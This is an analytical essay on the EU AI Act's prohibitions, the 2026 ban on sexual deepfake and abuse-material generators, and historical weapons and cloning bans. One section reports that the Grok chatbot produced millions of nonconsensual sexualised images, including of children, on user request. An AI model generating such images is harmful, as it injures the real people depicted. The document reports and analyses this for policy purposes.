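The evidence fits the idea that governments protected their own agencies. Parliament secured a ban on emotion recognition by employers and schools, but not by police and border guards. Several governments defended crime prediction tools, which some of them used. The exemption in the categorisation ban explicitly mentions law enforcement.

Other cases fit less well. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI, an American company that lets customers search billions of facial images taken from the internet. So at least one European police force had an interest in scraped databases, yet the governments accepted the ban on scraping, perhaps partly because it covers creating or expanding a database, while other rules govern identifying someone with it. The tax authority's profiling system also fits less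 well, because tax offices are government agencies too.

Industry's influence is harder to see. The ban on emotion recognition at work went against employers and software companies, but Microsoft had already announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion detection from its facial analysis service, which suggests that not every large supplier thought the market was worth a long fight. Advertisers may still analyse customers' emotions, but they did not have to defend this in the final talks because Parliament had never proposed banning it.

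Commercial interests are easier to see in the rules on exports. Parliament tried to stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad, but failed after long negotiations. García Majado mentions that the French company Idemia had earlier sold a facial recognition system to Chinese authorities, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold them a tool for analysing facial expressions. A European company may still sell a system abroad that Article 5 forbids at home, as long as nobody uses the system's results in the EU.

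Some practices were easier for lawmakers to define than others, which partly explains why the bans on them are stricter. Untargeted scraping is a recognisable act, but manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion, so the law has to consider its effects. García Majado classes the bans on scraping, emotion recognition, crime prediction and biometric categorisation as absolute, because they apply whatever a system's effects. She classes those on manipulation and social scoring as conditional, because they depend on a system's purpose or consequences.

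But this explains the form of the bans better than their scope. Emotion recognition is no harder to define at a border than in an office, and three of the four absolute prohibitions lost the most scope in the negotiations. The limits on the EU's powers over policing may also have played a part, since governments could defend these uses as a national matter. That argument is hard to separate from their interest in keeping the tools.

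Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The emotion-recognition ban is the best evidence that government interests mattered, and the manipulation ban shows that a prohibition can be narrow even without such interests.

### Clearview AI and conduct that was already illegal

Existing law may also explain why at least the ban on scraping came out stricter. No lawful business or police programme depends on a practice that is already illegal, so a new ban disrupts little. The European Commission says that untargeted scraping of faces to build a recognition database has no possible legal basis under EU data protection law.

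National regulators had reached that conclusion about Clearview before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million under the GDPR. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, a few months before the AI Act's ban took effect, and said that Clearview had not stopped its violations. The company, which has no office in the EU, replied that EU law did not apply to it and that the fine was unenforceable.

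In Clearview's case, a prohibition already existed, and the problem was enforcing it. The AI Act raises the maximum fine from the GDPR's 4% of worldwide turnover to 7%, but a larger fine makes little difference to a company that refuses to pay. The Act also bans putting scraping tools on the European market and using them, which gives regulators another way to act against suppliers and customers inside the EU.

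The ban does not cover voice recordings, or facial images that developers use only to train a model without identifying anyone. A company that built its database before February 2025 and has not expanded it by scraping since has to comply only with data protection law. In the Commission's view, a tool that searches the internet for matches to one person's photograph is targeted, and therefore legal under Article 5. AlgorithmWatch names the face search engine PimEyes, alongside Clearview, as an example of what the law prohibits. Whether the law does prohibit such a service depends on whether it collects faces in advance or only looks for them when a customer uploads a picture.

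But existing law doesn't explain the whole pattern. The GDPR also restricts the use of biometric data to reveal race, beliefs or sexual orientation, yet the categorisation ban, unlike the scraping ban, acquired an exemption for police work.

### Which bans could change conduct

A prohibition legally restricts people only if it removes a justification they could have used before. By that test, the scraping ban is largely symbolic, apart from its higher fines and its rules for suppliers.

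The categorisation ban goes further than the GDPR, whose exceptions for sensitive data include explicit consent. Article 5 of the AI Act has no such exception, so a social media company may not infer users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages, even if the users agree. Similarly, an employer cannot justify emotion recognition by arguing that staff consented or that the monitoring serves a legitimate business purpose. The emotion-recognition ban is probably the most restrictive of the six for private organisations, because it covers ordinary products that a call centre or recruitment agency might want to buy.

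The crime-prediction ban would require police to abandon a system that relies only on personal profiles, but they could redesign it around evidence of actual offences. That would be an improvement for people whom the old system would have flagged because of their nationality or relatives. The ban would not end predictive policing, and police who only score districts would not have to change anything.

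The Commission published its guidelines two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, so their examples show how it expects the law to apply, not which systems companies or agencies actually withdrew. Fines became possible only six months later. Until then, people could already rely on the bans in civil cases, which was one reason for applying them early.

Even a well-timed withdrawal would be weak evidence on its own. A company that stopped analysing its employees' voices in early 2025 might have done so because of the AI Act, the GDPR, union pressure or poor results. Microsoft's decision in 2022 came a year before Parliament voted for a ban on emotion recognition, so it can't count as compliance with one. A count of fines, by contrast, would understate the ban's effect, because it would miss suppliers that quietly removed a feature for European customers or never offered it to them.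 The most convincing evidence would be an operator citing Article 5 as its reason for giving up a system that was legal and in use in January 2025.

The Commission must assess every year whether the list of prohibitions needs amending, but it can't add or remove a prohibition on its own. García Majado would have preferred a faster procedure, because the ordinary legislative process may leave people unprotected while a new practice spreads. The ban on sexual deepfake tools had to go through that process in 2026.

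## How a ban on sexual deepfake tools passed in 2026

In January 2026 Spain proposed a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on it in about four months. They had agreed on the ban on live facial recognition more than two and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

### The images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on his social network X, where users can publicly ask it to edit a picture. In late December 2025 users began flooding it with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

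Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million, including 23,000 images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up its results to the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it counts only women. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so it is less precise than the total, but even with a large error there would be many thousands of images of children.

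Some individual cases drew attention. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok edited an image of Renée Good's corpse to show her in a bikini. A US immigration agent had killed her in Minneapolis on 7 January. X restricted the feature a week later, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

### From Spain's proposal to the Official Journal

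The Commission had already proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Its main aims were to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. After the Grok images appeared, Spain proposed adding a ban on sexual deepfake systems to this bill, and France supported it, according to the Spanish government press release *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026).

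The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating position, which included a ban, on 13 March. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its own position on 26 March, and the trilogue began the same day. By mid-April the two sides had agreed to ban both sexual deepfake systems and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They also agreed to word the bans narrowly to avoid covering harmless systems, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

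On 28 April the negotiators talked for 12 hours without reaching a deal. They disagreed about AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow only their own safety laws, while several governments and the centre-left objected. The deepfake ban was almost finished by then. Two days later, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) recorded a preliminary agreement on it, with only the definition of intimate parts still to be settled.

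The next round began on 6 May and produced a deal early the next morning that moved only machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the August deadline. Companies had until 2 December to comply with the new bans.

### What the two bans cover

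Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may sell such a system, put it into service or use it without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The person must consent to the AI generation or manipulation itself, so a woman who agreed to a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI-generated video based on it.

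The preamble by the European Parliament and Council excludes cartoonish bodies and unidentifiable people from the ban. People may also use AI systems to brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, but not to make it more revealing. Doctors may use such systems to treat a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

The ban also excludes images in which clothing covers the intimate parts. A draft from April would have included body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, but the final preamble leaves this out. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, so the ban probably does not cover all of the images that prompted it. Some bikini pictures may still count, because the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks. The estimates of two or three million "sexualised" images therefore do not measure how many would now be illegal to make.

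Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The ban applies regardless of consent, and the preamble includes wholly synthetic material, so the child need not be a real person. There is an exception for cases "where a 'without right' defence applies under national law". This allows police to generate such material for a criminal investigation and testers to check whether a system's safeguards work.

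### Purpose-built apps and general image models

Article 5(1a) treats suppliers differently according to what their system is for. A ban on every system capable of producing the forbidden images would have covered much of the industry, because a general image model can draw nudes as well as landscapes.

A provider may not put on the market a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. A system for making nude images of consenting adults can remain legal, but according to the preamble, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown.

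The provider of a general model breaks the law only if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

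| Case | Does the provider break the ban? | Does a business that uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes | Yes, if it makes such images |
| A general model that readily produces nudes of real people and has no adequate safeguards | Yes | Only if it makes such images on purpose |
| A general model with up-to-date safeguards, which a user gets around in an unforeseen way | Probably not, if the provider then corrects the fault | Yes |
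| A general model that a user retrains extensively to make such images | Probably not the original provider | Yes |

The table refers to businesses because the Act's duties for users do not apply to purely personal activity. If a teenager uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the AI Act applies to the app's provider, but only other laws, such as criminal law, apply to the teenager.

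The preamble suggests a range of safeguards:

- removing unsuitable images from the training data and training the model to refuse requests;
- filtering what users ask for and what the system produces;
- restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it.

A provider does not have to adopt all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art, which will change as techniques improve, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report.

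This wording is less strict than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. The April draft described the duty as one "of means rather than ends", meaning that a provider must take proper precautions but does not have to guarantee the result. The final text drops this phrase but keeps "reasonable and adequate", which suggests the same reading. In Kaplow's terms, the ban is close to a rule for purpose-built apps and a standard for general models.

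Providers had no final guidance on that standard when the ban began to apply. The European Commission published draft guidelines the same day and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### Why it took months

The deepfake ban passed faster than the ban on live facial recognition, partly because it was added to an existing law. In 2021 the institutions were writing a whole law on AI, and the facial recognition ban had to wait for the rest of it. In 2026 Article 5 already existed, with fines and authorities to enforce it, so negotiators only had to add two points and their conditions. The deepfake ban also met far less resistance.

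The victims of sexual deepfake tools were easy to see because women could find their own altered photographs on X, whereas people scanned by a police camera in a station seldom find out. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes a statement by Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, describing the victims as "a schoolgirl, a colleague, a mother, a daughter".

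Some politicians were victims themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked four men and 46 women (about one in six female members) to deepfake pornography. These counts include members whose names appeared only in old search results or on pages advertising undressing apps. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The study came out in October, too late to influence the vote, but some members may have known about their own cases earlier.

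No government agency needed undressing apps for its work, and the behaviour of Spain and France is good evidence that this helped the ban pass. In the negotiations on the original Act, Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing and France insisted on excluding national security. In 2026 both governments led the campaign for the new ban. The police did have a use for generated child abuse material in investigations, and the law makes an exception for that use.

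The August deadline also helped the ban, because governments wanted to postpone the high-risk rules before companies had to obey them. In February their ambassadors had already asked for a quick agreement. A separate bill on deepfakes would have needed its own Commission proposal and would have had no such deadline. But being part of a larger bill also put the ban at risk, and on 28 April the whole bill failed because of a dispute about machinery and medical devices.

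Politicians who wanted fewer AI rules could support the ban. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's other lead negotiator, belongs to the centre-right group that had pushed to relax the rules for industrial AI. In Parliament's press release, she welcomed that the deal would "pause the high-risk requirements" and said that politics could move as fast as technology. Her side gave up little by accepting the ban, since it was worded narrowly and a provider that already blocked such images had little to change.

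There was little to negotiate, probably mainly because no government used these tools, and the negotiators finished by July mainly because of the deadline. Neither reason explains why the ban came in 2026, since undressing apps were not new and the original Act had not banned them. Grok brought a problem associated with obscure websites to a major social network when a suitable bill was already before Parliament and the Council.

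### Did existing law already cover the harm?

Much of the conduct was already illegal or regulated. EU directives require countries to punish child sexual abuse material and certain kinds of violence against women, including some sexual deepfakes. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. One argument against a further ban is that it punishes the same people twice and leaves the actual problem, enforcement, unsolved.

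Until late April, the Council's text exempted conduct covered by these criminal law directives from the ban on use. The Council dropped the exemption after Parliament objected. The final preamble instead restates the rule that governments may not punish someone twice for the same offence.

Supporters of the ban reply that the older laws act too late. Shultz and colleagues find that these laws apply only after the harm has occurred, depend on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small, often offshore sites. McNamara described the ban as "stopping it at source". Martínez Collado's article in the Spanish newspaper Público, *La UE amplía la lucha contra los 'deepfake' sexuales* (2026), also stresses that the ban makes technology companies responsible as well as the abusers.

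This reply is convincing about who should be responsible, because criminal law mainly applies to the person who makes or shares an image, and one app can serve thousands of such people. It is less convincing as a response to Grok, because the DSA's strictest duties already applied to X as a large platform. The ban adds most to existing law for smaller suppliers, but an offshore site can ignore it, much as Clearview AI ignored European data protection fines.

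The Commission's first step, on 2 December, suggests that it still needs the older law to reach such suppliers. It used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to impose duties on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars as well. They also point out that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new rules in the US and UK require removal within 48 hours.

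### A counterweight to the delays?

The law that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) describes the ban as the "one widely supported measure" in a package that critics called a rollback of protections "dressed up as simplification". McNamara came closest to presenting the ban as a counterweight to the rest of the package when he said, "Alongside simplification measures, we are banning nudification apps", but he did not say that Parliament had accepted the delay in return for the ban.

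The order of events makes such a trade unlikely. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared, and by March both sides wanted the ban, so neither had to offer the other anything in return. In its April notes, the Council also asked governments about the ban and the disputed product rules in separate questions, without offering one for the other. Spain wanted the ban but opposed moving product rules out of the Act, a change it regarded as deregulation.

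The ban may still have made the package easier to defend in public, since anyone voting for the delay was also voting against undressing apps. But it did not make up for the protections people lost through the delay. In mid-April more than 40 organisations warned Parliament that the changes would weaken safeguards, particularly for biometric identification. The delayed rules include the limits on police searches of recorded footage.

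## What made bans on other technologies possible

The bans on live facial recognition and on sexual deepfake tools came from the same three EU institutions, so we can't tell from them which conditions matter elsewhere. Bans on other technologies allow a wider comparison. In the 1990s states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, anti-personnel mines, chemical weapons and the cloning of human beings, and most have kept to those bans. States have discussed fully autonomous weapons for 13 years without banning them.

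### Blinding laser weapons

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, but a strong enough beam can also destroy a soldier's eyesight. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. That proposal failed, as did Sweden's 1988 proposal to forbid any use of lasers as weapons against people. A legal memorandum in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited these failures as a sign that the idea lacked international support.

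Seven years later, on 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The CCW, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike, and its members decide by consensus.

After 1988, the Red Cross held four meetings of experts, who explained that no treatment could restore a destroyed eye and that armies would have to support blinded veterans for life. It used this evidence to persuade governments in private and did not try to shame them in public.

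The proposed ban had also become narrower. The Red Cross wanted the text to read "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". The United States, which had resisted any rule until 1995, wanted to cover only weapons built to blind people, and its version prevailed. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. An army may still use a laser to kill. It may also blind someone by accident with a range-finder, though it must take feasible precautions to avoid this.

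Armies gave up little when states banned permanently blinding lasers. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) finds that blinding lasers reached only targets that other direct-fire weapons could also reach. The US Army was developing at least ten laser weapons at the time, but mainly for use against optical sensors. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) adds that soldiers could instead use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, and that no state had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict.

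A ban on a specific technology can lose its justification if the facts change. The Red Cross had argued that victims of blinding lasers could never recover, but Just Security objects that treatments for blindness are improving. A cure would weaken the reason for the ban without making the rule harder for armies to understand or obey.

Blinding lasers were no more useful to armies in 1988 than in 1995, so their low military value can't by itself explain why the later attempt to ban them succeeded. The medical evidence and the narrower wording probably helped, and the end of the Cold War may have helped too.

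### Anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines were already in wide use when campaigners set out to ban them. Armies considered them a cheap, legal and effective way to protect borders and positions.

Campaigners first had to show how much harm landmines did. Few governments knew how many people mines injured until field hospitals collected figures, and photographs of people who had lost limbs showed who the victims were. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, soon had more than a thousand member organisations, and Princess Diana used her fame to support the cause. The campaign also drew on studies which found that mines had little effect on how wars ended.

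In 1996, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. They only tightened the existing rules, for example by requiring that mines be detectable. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Participants could take decisions by a two-thirds majority, and only countries that publicly supported a ban had full voting rights. The talks took 14 months, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

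Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. The treaty defines such a mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Mines meant for vehicles therefore remain legal, as do charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. Members may also keep a few anti-personnel mines to train people in clearing them.

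Canada's procedure produced a strict treaty because governments that wanted to keep their landmines could stay out. Watts lists China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas among those that stayed out. Governments in the EU mostly don't have this option, because a law passed by a qualified majority also binds those that voted against it. So a government that wanted its police to use live facial recognition had more reason to fight for exceptions than one that wanted to keep its mines.

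*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws a different lesson from landmines, arguing that states are more likely to obey moderate rules, like those of 1996, than a complete ban. Watts, however, thinks the CCW's rules on mines require little that a careful army would not already do to protect civilians. More countries may obey a weaker rule simply because it requires less of them.

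Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the Ottawa treaty after giving notice in 2025. Their governments had come to believe that they needed mines to defend themselves, although mines were as harmful to civilians as in 1997 and the treaty's definition had not changed. This is good evidence that military value still matters long after a state has accepted a ban.

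### Chemical weapons

States first tried to ban poison gas in 1899, before any major army had much of it. Both sides nevertheless used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use again but let countries keep their stockpiles, and many reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they had to destroy the ones they owned. An international organisation inspects military sites and chemical plants to check that members comply. Diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. They relied more on scientists and the chemical industry than on a mass campaign.

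The United States and the Soviet Union owned by far the largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, and in 1990, before the international ban, they agreed to destroy most of them. Both had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces as substitutes. Some poorer states had fewer alternatives, and Iraq had used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s.

Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, so negotiators could not simply ban a list of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, even though the treaty bans armies from filling shells with it.

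One permitted purpose is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control". The treaty defines riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. Police may use tear gas against demonstrators, but soldiers may not use it "as a method of warfare". The rule is stricter in war partly because troops under attack can't quickly tell tear gas from nerve gas and may respond with something worse. The permission also suited governments whose police already used tear gas. Decades later, governments likewise kept emotion recognition legal for their police when the AI Act banned it in offices and schools.

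### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That October, at a summit of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, the members' heads of state and government called for a ban on human cloning. The Council opened a protocol against it for signature on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the Dolly announcement, and 19 countries signed that day. Because the leaders had called for the ban themselves, it didn't need a long public campaign.

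The protocol prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", whether living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus, and it allows no exceptions. But it leaves each country to decide what counts as a "human being", so it does not settle whether scientists may clone embryos for research. Cloning animals, or human cells and tissue, stays legal.

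Hardly anyone with influence wanted to clone a person. A few fertility doctors and a small religious movement announced plans, but no army, police force or large industry depended on the technique. Infertile couples could turn to IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption. Cloning was also obviously dangerous, since scientists had needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep.

The scope of a proposed ban affected whether countries could agree on it, as a dispute at the United Nations shows. Almost all governments agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty to do so. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which several countries wanted to allow. The talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty.

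However, cloning is a weak test of whether a ban can restrain people. No claim to have cloned a child has been confirmed, in countries with or without a ban, and technical difficulty may explain this just as well as the law does.

### Fully autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to ban such weapons. The next year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held the first of three informal expert meetings on them, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model in *Precedent for Preemption*, because states had adopted it before anyone used the weapon in war.

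The talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a draft treaty. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate" possible rules by 2028 but did not commit to making them binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations. Most countries favour a binding agreement, but those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. For now, only the general laws of war restrict these weapons.

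Autonomous weapons appeal to armies because they react faster than a human operator and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Remotely piloted drones can replace them in some missions but lack both advantages. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

It is also hard to say what a ban would cover. Crootof (2015) complained in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that nobody had coherently defined autonomy for the law of war. Negotiators have since moved towards a simple description based on selecting and attacking targets, but some missile defence systems have long done this without anyone calling for their abolition. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and operators can switch it on or off. From outside, an autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one.

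The campaigners against autonomous weapons could have left the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each did so after one failed attempt, whereas this one stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. In 2020 only 30 of the CCW's member states supported a ban, and no influential government had taken the lead as Canada had on mines. A treaty without the countries that build autonomous weapons might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

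### Do states give up only weapons they don't need?

Watts thinks that a weapon's effectiveness may be the most important factor in whether states will accept limits on it. He distinguishes two kinds of effectiveness: reaching enemies whom other weapons can't reach, and winning battles or wars. He also considers:

- whether the weapon is new, and how widely armies have deployed it;
- whether military hospitals can treat the wounds;
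- whether it threatens to upset the military or social order;
- how notorious it is with the public.

Incendiary weapons such as napalm support his view. Burns are among the most painful injuries in war, and many governments called for a ban in the early 1970s. But incendiaries are useful in combat because flames can reach soldiers in bunkers and caves, and the CCW's members only restricted attacks near civilians. If governments chose which weapons to ban based on suffering alone, incendiaries would have been a better candidate than blinding lasers.

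Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives military usefulness a similar role in *Army of None* (2018). He argues that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with how useful armies think it is, and on how many countries have to cooperate. He also values simple rules, for much the same reason as Schelling.

The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to stigma, and chemical weapons are his main case. In an interview in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he said that the public got used to images of civilians killed in air raids but never to images of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies owned gas without using it, the more people believed that nobody should use it. Eventually the taboo "increasingly served as its own rationale" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Syria and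 the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*), and governments no longer had to show that gas was crueller than bombs.

Watts replies to such explanations that gas never offered much military advantage and mostly served to terrorise or harass. The two accounts are hard to separate, because a taboo can make a weapon less useful. An army that never expects to use gas won't train its soldiers to fight with it or develop better ways to deliver it.

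The stigma against chemical weapons led the Syrian government to lie about using gas but did not make it stop. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the large chemical attack in Syria had reinforced the norm, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and Syria then joined the treaty. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

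The ban on mines is harder for Watts to explain, since armies had deployed them widely and valued them. He accepts that patient campaigning can make even such a weapon notorious enough to regulate. Price's approach explains the ban better, because the campaign changed what governments thought about mines even though the mines themselves stayed the same. But the strongest armies mostly kept theirs, as Watts would expect.

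Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, is more optimistic about restricting useful technologies. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he argues from the history of nuclear weapons that shared norms and organised groups of experts can slow, redirect or stop the spread of technologies that states find strategically attractive. Watts uses the same weapons as his best example of resistance to regulation because he looks at whether the laws of war specifically prohibit them, and the states that own them have always refused to accept such a prohibition. Maas also counts it as a success that many countries capable of building nuclear weapons have not done so.

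### Would the laser ban work for killer robots?

Crootof combined Watts's factors with her own study of past bans and identified 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Several concern military value, such as whether the weapon is ineffective and whether armies have other ways to achieve the same end. Others concern the rule itself, including whether its scope is clear and whether violations are identifiable. She found that many of the conditions favoured the laser ban, but only one, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

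Human Rights Watch admitted that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons might revolutionise it, and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was all the more urgent. Crootof answers that the same difference makes states less willing to accept a ban. Both can be right, since the urgency of a ban has little bearing on whether states will agree to it.

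Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought that states were unlikely to agree to a specific treaty soon. Crootof called the weapons uniquely effective, but Watts stressed that nobody yet knew how effective they would be. That uncertainty also gives governments a reason to refuse, because they don't want to give up an option before they know what it is worth. The prediction held through the next ten years of talks, but those talks do not show whose reason was better.

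Crootof and Watts also differ on how novelty affects a ban. Crootof lists familiarity as a factor that makes weapons easier to ban, because governments understand what they are giving up. Watts finds the record mixed and cites the view that military officers distrust weapons that don't resemble earlier ones, which can make new weapons easier to suppress. The laser ban partly fits both views, because the weapon was new but the injury it caused was familiar.

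The campaign against killer robots has often said that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, as earlier campaigns said about mines. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that, by this argument, the weapons would become acceptable once machines could tell the difference. They would put human dignity first and object to letting a machine decide to kill anyone, including soldiers. As facial recognition improves, opponents who base their case on its false alerts face the same problem.

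Campaigners could also avoid having to define a banned category of weapon by asking for a duty of human control over every weapon. Negotiators would then have to agree on how much control is enough. Such a duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and leaves more to later judgement.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists other conditions that campaigns need, including money, strong partners, governments that are still unsure of their policy and an issue that campaigners can present in a new way. The killer robots campaign had many partners, but the condition it lacked most was uncertainty among the major military powers, which had already decided they wanted more freedom to develop the technology. The military law scholar Trabucco considers AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright" but too important to leave unregulated.

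### Six conditions compared

The table scores the five cases and the EU's ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) against six conditions drawn from this literature. The scores describe the situation when states negotiated each ban or, for autonomous weapons, in 2026. "Partly" means the condition held for some users, uses or breaches but not others.

| Case | Low value to powerful users | Available substitutes | Visible harm | Definable line | Detectable breach | Action before wide adoption |
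|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons (no ban) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Real-time RBI by police | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |

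Some of these scores are debatable. Few people had been blinded by a laser weapon, but blindness is easy to imagine, so lasers get a "yes" for visible harm. They get only a "partly" for detectable breach because, although doctors can recognise the injury, a state can hide what it designed a weapon to do. Police valued real-time RBI far more for finding terrorists and kidnapped children than for catching shoplifters. They could often search recordings instead, unless they had to find somebody within the hour.

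All four successful bans had a clear line between what was banned and what was allowed, and autonomous weapons have no such line. But a clear line is not enough. In 1139 a church council condemned the crossbow. Everyone could recognise a crossbow and nobody could hide its use, yet armies kept using it because it killed armoured knights. Attempts to ban submarines in the twentieth century also failed.

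Early action is not enough either. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, before air forces existed. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and it did little to restrain bombing in later wars. Early action is also not necessary, since armies had used mines and gas for decades before the treaties of the 1990s.

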